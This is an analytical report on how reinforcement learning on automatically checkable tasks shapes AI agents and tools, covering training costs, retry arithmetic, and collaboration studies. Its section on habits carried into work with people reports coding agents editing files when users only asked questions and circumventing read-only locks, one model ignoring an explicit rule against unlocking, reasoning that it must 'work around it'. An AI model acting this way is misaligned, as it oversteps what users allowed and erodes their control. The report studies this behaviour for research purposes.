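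Suh and colleagues' results partly support Reed. Training with pretend users taught the assistant almost nothing that real people valued, and training with simulated users modelled on real messages worked better. But those messages came from an existing collection, and the assistant never interacted with a real user during training. Simulation may therefore be enough once someone has collected data from real use. Reed calls part of his argument a guess. He also relies on RL generalising poorly beyond what a model was trained on, whereas Lambert reports that gains carry over to new questions and some other domains.

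The signal from ordinary use can also be weak. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on what users type after they receive an answer. A reply such as "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" counts as positive. "Okay, next question" gives almost no information about the answer, so in such cases the labelling instructions allow the label to be based on the answer's quality instead. Users who are happy with a wrong answer also type much the same thing as users who are happy with a right one. Real use is most informative when the outcome becomes known later, such as when a patient recovers or a program fails.

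### How far the premise fails

Premise 2b is false as a claim about what is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant and Buçinca and colleagues' decision support were both trained, with forms of RL, on automatic scores of what a person, or a model of one, achieved with help. Both helped the real people who used them.

The cases are much weaker evidence that such training works well on a large scale. Cursor trains on a large scale but rewards acceptance. Wu and colleagues and Suh and colleagues trained small models, and their studies with people relied mostly on what participants liked. AssistanceZero works in one game, and the decision-support system chose among a few options. None of these studies trained the same model with the same computing power on both the answer reward and the assisted reward, so they can't show whether helpers improve more slowly than solvers (premise 3).

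A defender can therefore still argue that scoring help is harder than scoring answers, and the evidence supports this. OpenAI had an answer key for CriticGPT in the form of inserted bugs, but still rewarded it for how its critiques looked to raters instead of for what reviewers found with them. The difficulty was that a reviewer needed 50 minutes to produce something to check.

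## What still ties checkable tasks to autonomy

Checkability and autonomy are logically independent, but a defender of premise 2a needs only a tendency for them to occur together. Such a tendency could have several causes. Training a model with people is expensive because it takes their time. A checker lets an agent correct its own mistakes while it works. People slow down any process they take part in. A model that has practised alone may carry its habits into work with people.

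### Training without people

If a developer runs a million training episodes and each takes five minutes of a person's time, the total is about 83,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 42 people. If each episode takes 50 minutes, as it did for the reviewers who tested OpenAI's CriticGPT, the total is about 833,000 hours. Running a ten-second set of tests on each episode instead would take about 2,800 hours of computer time, which 1,000 machines could finish in under three hours.

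At $50 an hour, the 83,000 hours would cost about $4.2 million, which a large AI company can afford. Getting the responses in time is harder. As with Cursor's Tab, people usually have to respond to the current version of the model, so the developer can't simply reuse old responses. Even with 1,000 people on call, each would have to work for 83 hours, and training would stop whenever they did. The developer may not be able to find 1,000 people to hire if the task needs specialists such as cardiologists.

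Automatic scoring removes only some of this cost. Tests can score a program that a person and a model wrote together, but the person still has to help write it. Episodes are cheapest when a program does the checking and no person takes part, so developers mostly run those, and the model practises working alone.

Some evidence suggests that this makes models worse at responding to people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with ordinary RLVR, in which it answers each mathematics problem once. They then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it failed, it gave the same wrong answer five times. They also compared several published models before and after RL. The share of distinct answers fell in all of them, from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4%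 in one with 1.5 billion.

The proposed explanation is that RL concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. If a model ignores the feedback and gives one answer 90% of the time, two attempts will match at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If it instead spreads its probability evenly over five answers, two attempts will match 20% of the time.

The remedy, which took no human time, was to add "try again" after each wrong answer during training, give smaller rewards for correct answers that came later, and penalise repetition. This improved success over several turns by up to 14% compared with ordinary RL, mostly in tests on a model with 3 billion parameters.

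A different group, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They used the same small model and an easier set of school arithmetic problems. Models trained to answer once did about as well as models trained with feedback when both had eight turns to solve a problem. The models trained with feedback were worse at answering in one turn. The group concluded that training with feedback is unnecessary when the problem already contains all the information needed to solve it.

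Their test has a weakness, however, because they set the model's randomness to zero. A model then normally gives the same response to the same question, so eight separate attempts would be little better than one. Their ordinary model did about as well with eight rounds of feedback as with eight separate attempts. If those attempts were nearly identical, the model gained almost nothing from being told it was wrong, which matches the first group's finding.

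A message that says only "try again" is also a poor substitute for a person, who usually explains what is wrong. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests current agents with a more realistic user. It has 101 tasks for agents that operate a computer through typed commands, each in two versions. In one, the agent receives complete instructions and works alone. In the other, a scripted user gives the instructions in pieces, changes some of them, and occasionally asks for something the agent ought to question. The same program checks the final result in both versions.

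Eleven models running in Claude Code passed 47.4% of the tasks alone and 46.8% with the user. But about 18% of the runs turned from failure into success when the user was present, and about as many turned from success into failure. Models did better with the user when they asked for missing information and took in corrections. Those that did worse tended to start work on partial instructions.

*RealCLI* reports that 91.0% of the successful runs with a user failed at least one check of how well the agent had collaborated. This sounds worse than it is because each task tests six situations, and an agent that handled each one correctly two-thirds of the time, independently, would handle all six only 9% of the time. The rates for individual situations suggest that models are good at following the latest request but bad at reconciling it with everything else. They passed 98.8% of the situations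 in which the user changed the requirements several times, but only 54.4% of those that tested whether they kept to earlier constraints and 29.3% of those with conflicting instructions.

Across the 11 models, the pass rate when working alone is positively correlated with the collaboration score in all three agent programs, at about 0.65 in Claude Code and much more weakly in Codex. This is weak evidence against the idea that practice at working alone makes models worse collaborators. Some models don't fit the pattern. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed similar shares of the tasks alone in Claude Code (42.6% and 44.6%), but K3 scored 41.4 out of 100 for collaboration and Sol scored 14.7.

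Other studies are similarly divided. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that agents which do well alone can collapse in simple teamwork, and attributes this to a blind spot in current training, but the agents' partners were other AI systems. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) reports that models which perform better alone tend to involve a human partner more selectively, as a good collaborator would, but it tested only four models on a maze. *Kolab* (2026) reports that even GPT-6 struggles to predict and understand how people work with AI. None of these studies compared a model before and after long training without people, so they can't isolate the effect of that training.

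The first link therefore holds as far as cost is concerned, and the harm to collaboration is plausible but poorly measured. Checkability itself doesn't cause whatever harm there is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that RLHF, which developers use for work with no answer key, can also hinder collaboration when it scores one reply at a time.

### Checking while the system works

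Easily checked tasks are easier for developers to train on, and a checker is also useful after training because the agent can keep working until the result passes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives this use after training as the main reason his estimates for easily verified software tasks far exceed those for ordinary ones. The agent can write the tests itself, and if those might be wrong, other copies of the model can write more. Poor decisions then matter less, because the next round of tests exposes many of them.

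The effect of retrying can be large. Suppose an agent solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a sound checker tells it when to stop. The chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

An agent that fails 19 times out of 20 can thus solve the problem about 95% of the time, with nobody watching.

This depends on the checker being sound. Suppose it also accepts 2% of wrong answers. On each attempt, the chance of an accepted right answer is 5%, and the chance of an accepted wrong one is 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%, so only about 72% of accepted answers are right. If the agent stops at the first accepted answer, it will deliver a right answer about 71% of the time, a wrong one about 27% of the time, and none otherwise. More attempts won't improve the 72%, since they produce more accepted wrong answers as well as more right ones.

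The attempts also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Greenblatt says in a footnote that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks. Some tasks are simply too hard for the model, and it fails them every time. An average success rate of 5% per attempt can therefore lead to very different results:

| Where the 5% comes from | Success within 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance per attempt | 95% |
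| Half the tasks have a 10% chance, the rest none | 50% |
| One task in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% |

*LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, shows how far real agents are from the first row. Late in training, the agent solved 87.9% of its tasks at least once in eight attempts and failed the other 12.1% every time. It solved 39.4% all eight times. If every task had been equally hard, that 39.4% would imply a success rate of about 89% per attempt, and the agent would almost never have failed a task all eight times. A model that repeats the same wrong answer when told to try again has the same problem.

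Greenblatt also ranks tasks by who can check them. Tasks that the agent can check for itself come first. Tasks that the developer can check in training but the agent can't check in use, such as a competition problem with a hidden answer, come second. Tasks that are hard for anyone to check come last. He thinks the gap between the first and second groups is much larger than the gap between the second and third, though this is his impression and he gives no measurements. If he is right, most of the advantage of checkable work comes from the agent's ability to test its own results, and a smaller part comes from the training method blamed in the original argument.

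A person who has the same checker also benefits. Suppose a mathematician using Lean can suggest a method that raises the model's chance of proving a lemma from 5% to 15% per attempt. The model would then need 19 attempts instead of 59 for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt costs a few cents and takes a few seconds, saving 40 attempts isn't worth five minutes of the mathematician's time. If each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes a day, the hint saves more than a month. If the model has no chance without the hint, the hint is the only thing that helps, as when Marc Lackenby saw how to repair the proof that Google's system had abandoned.

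Checks that are reliable and easy to run favour autonomy, because repeated attempts can replace some of the advice a person would give. This is the strongest of the causal links. It applies to problems that the system can solve occasionally and attempts that take few resources, and it weakens as the checker gets worse. Greenblatt still expects large returns from a person who spends about 15 minutes a day giving an agent tips on a long project, even one that is easy to check, because agents lose sight of the larger aim and make mistakes that an outsider would notice. He adds that the models aren't very good at using the advice.

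### Gwern on speed and intelligence

Gwern has an economic argument for agents and an argument from intelligence. The economic one is about delay. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, and a machine does the rest $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

When $h$ is one half, this can never exceed 2, however fast the machine becomes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that involves a person in each decision would lose to one that doesn't.

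The pressure to remove people grows as machines improve. Suppose an office's AI system takes 60 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes five minutes to review it. Dropping the review cuts the total from 65 minutes to 60, so the office produces 8% more reports an hour. If a new model prepares the report in six minutes, dropping the review cuts the total from 11 minutes to six, and the office produces 83% more.

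Gwern also describes how the human's role shrank in "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and the person picked among them. By around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the person's remaining job was mostly to prepare openings. Involving a person who can no longer judge the machine's choices makes the result worse as well as slower.

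The calculation assumes that speed is valuable and that the person adds nothing. A town council may take weeks to set a parking charge that an agent could set in a second, but the council would gain little from the extra speed because the effect on shops takes months to appear. In the office, suppose one report in 20 contains an error that takes two hours to fix later. That averages six minutes per report, so a five-minute review that catches every error is worth keeping.

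The argument does not depend on whether a task is checkable. A person delays a trade, a medical decision or a reply to a customer whether or not a program could score it. Checkability affects only what the firm loses by leaving the person out. If a program catches half of the errors in the reports before anyone reads them, a person's review takes five minutes and saves only three minutes' worth of trouble, so the office will probably drop it. This strengthens the second link, but it does not depend on RL, since the office would make the same calculation about software written by hand.

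The argument from intelligence is that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can act as a tool by only communicating, and can also take other actions when they help. Gwern adds that acting makes a system better at thinking, since it can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and what to try next. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict human players' moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

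The proof is valid for the best possible systems, but it is less informative about the ones developers train. Gwern recognises this and makes the proof conditional on the agent having enough data to learn when to stop acting. If an agent has learned that acting usually earns reward, it may act when a user wants only an answer, and a plain tool would then serve the user better.

Most of the advantages Gwern lists also don't require autonomy in the sense this report uses. A research assistant that decides which pages to open and how long to search takes many actions, but the person who reads its summary can still decide what to conclude and what to do. His argument favours systems that act over systems that only calculate, whether or not a person directs them. It doesn't require a program to do the scoring either. Choosing which patients' records to read would help a diagnostic system even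 if only doctors could judge the diagnosis.

### Habits carried into work with people

The remaining link is that a model may bring habits from long solo training into its work with people. Almeida complains of this but gives no measurements. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement for the Chinese company's largest model, lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations and attributes it to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training. When the user's intention is unclear, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, but it published no experiment to support the explanation.

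In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured this kind of behaviour in K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They cut off 100 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code partway through, and had another AI system continue as the user for up to three exchanges. In one test the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, and never requested a change. K3 changed files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek in 15 and Terra in 6. When asked how feasible a feature was, DeepSeek built it and reported, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

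A human reviewer who checked a sample of the cases agreed with only about 55% of the positive verdicts, after weighting, because the other edits were trivial and touched only comments or documents. On a general scale from 1 to 10 for going beyond the user's request, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score. Overstepping therefore happens in a minority of sessions, and it depends more on the situation than on the model.

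In another test, the file that the agent needed to edit was read-only. All three models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. They may have taken it for a fault to repair. Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule that read-only files must not be edited or unlocked. DeepSeek and Terra never broke the rule, but K3 broke it in 13 sessions. In one of these, K3 acknowledged the rule in its reasoning and continued, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it."

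Lim and Neo see this as support for Moonshot's account. It confirms the behaviour but not its cause, because they didn't compare K3 with a version that had less long-task training. The same small DeepSeek model played the user and judged the results, and they tested no Claude models. *RealCLI* also complicates this account, because K3 did 8 to 12 percentage points better with the scripted user than alone in all three agent programs. A model can evidently benefit from a user's corrections and still do things the user didn't ask for.

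Product design also has an effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study of about 7,500 runs in which agents carried out harmless, properly authorised tasks. Programs that let the agent proceed freely, such as Claude Code and Codex, took unrequested actions much more often than one that asks before continuing. In Claude Code, the rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do. Users who don't think to write such a sentence won't get its benefit.

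Some habits from agent training are useful to anybody. *LEGO-RL* lists what its coding agent did at the start and end of a training run, with 420 attempts at each point:

| Habit | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the tests | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the fault before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |

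A programmer who works alongside an agent would welcome all of these. Unlike the audits, this study compares one model before and after RL, so it is better evidence that training forms habits. But the researchers looked for signs of careful engineering, and their list doesn't include asking the user a question or staying within the scope of a request.

Training with users can also leave a model with unwanted habits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on customer-service and personal-assistant tasks, in which a simulated user held back some information that the model had to ask for. Afterwards the model asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers responded by adding two automatic graders to the reward. One penalised needless content such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised replies that asked for clarification instead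 of answering. CollabLLM had also learned to ask too much. Models seem to carry over habits from whatever they practise most, so the problem isn't limited to checkable tasks or to working alone.

Developers can therefore change the habits by changing the practice, sometimes without involving people. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask a simulated user about incomplete programming requests. The reward favoured questions that mattered for the task and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In *CollabBench* (2026), a small model trained on collaborative tasks helped 15 real participants finish in significantly fewer steps than the untrained version. Participants found one trained version efficient but cold, and a reward for warmth raised their ratings with little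 change in the number of steps.

These studies are small, and data on real people are scarce. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses 400 sessions in which people worked with a web agent and sometimes intervened. Agents that used this data to predict when a user would step in were rated 36.8% more useful. Because 400 sessions are so few compared with a million automatic episodes, there is reason to expect the habits of solo work to dominate unless developers work to counter them. But the improvement from so few sessions suggests that the effort needn't be enormous.

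### The claim restated

Several of these links depend on human time. Developers leave people out of training because waiting for them is expensive, firms leave them out of finished products for much the same reason, and habits follow from the training that developers can afford. The form of the argument that survives is that **RL favours whatever a developer can score reliably without waiting for a person.**

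This differs from the original claim because it doesn't mention agents, tools or autonomy. The systems it favours include some of each:

| What is being trained | Scored by | Wait for a person in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-writing model, used alone or by a mathematician | Lean | None |
| Assistant practising with a simulated user | Tests on the finished work | None |
| Code suggestions in a popular editor | Whether users accept them | Almost none, since they are working anyway |
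| Critic for human reviewers | Bugs the reviewers find with its help | Up to about 50 minutes |
| Tutor | What the student can later do alone | Days or weeks |

Slow outcomes hold training back in the same way, but they affect agents and tools alike. An agent that sets parking charges has to wait as long to see the effect on shops as a tool that only recommends charges does.

If computing for an episode costs $1 and a person's time costs $60 an hour, an episode with five minutes of human time costs $6. A budget of $6 million then buys one million episodes with people or six million without them. If computing costs $20 an episode instead, an episode costs $25 with a person and $20 without, so the same budget buys only 25% more episodes without people. Long agent tasks use a lot of computing, so the claim is strongest where episodes are short and cheap.

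Human time spent before training is much less of an obstacle, because the developer can spread it over many episodes. A $20,000 copy of a website used for a million episodes adds two cents to the cost of each. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company or one day's work, and that nobody will build practice environments for those. He tells of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that this would need one training set-up for the way her laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task, while a human assistant would learn both on the job.

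If Patel is right, the restated claim implies that reinforcement learning favours skills used in many workplaces over skills specific to one, whoever is in charge of the work. He was writing in 2025, and his point would be weaker if a system could learn reliably on the job.

If the claim is right, developers will keep using programs in place of people during training, including programs that play the user. The Beam developers already do this, and *Kolab* proposes it as the next step. We should also expect companies with popular products to train on their users' reactions, as Cursor does, and few to reward a system for what its users learn.

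If reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks rather than agents as such, coding agents and provers should improve quickly. Tools that can be scored the same way, such as code completion and assistants that fill in a step of a proof, should improve just as quickly. Progress should be slower for tools whose benefit appears only in somebody's later judgment, and for agents doing work that only experts can judge. If the original argument were right, agents would improve quickly and tools slowly.

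Developers' choices are harder to predict, because the economic pressure Gwern describes and the value of self-checking also affect them. Moonshot's announcement is at least consistent with the claim. Its main examples include 24-hour attempts to speed up graphics processor programs and a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip, both with results that could be measured by running programs. Moonshot also concedes that K3 has a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies train on automatic scores too, so a developer that does this can evidently still offer a better user experience if it chooses to.

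The clearest evidence against the restated claim would be an experiment in which a developer split a budget equally between episodes with people and automatic ones, and found that both improved the model equally on the same tests, even though the automatic episodes were far more numerous. This result is plausible because AssistanceZero's simulated builder came from very few recordings of people, so a little human data can be very useful when a program can generate much more from it.

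It would also count against the claim if reliable scores that are easy to obtain repeatedly failed to produce gains. Ease alone is not enough, as Suh and colleagues found with their role-playing simulator, so the claim needs the word "reliably". But a defender could then call any score unreliable once it had failed. A fair test would require measuring how well the score agrees with people's judgments before training starts.

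The claim would still be true but much less interesting if tools for slow, uncheckable work improved as fast as coding agents without any training of their own. The gains from automatic scoring would then be spreading to everything the model does. Developers would still prefer to train without people, but that preference would have little effect on which products lag.
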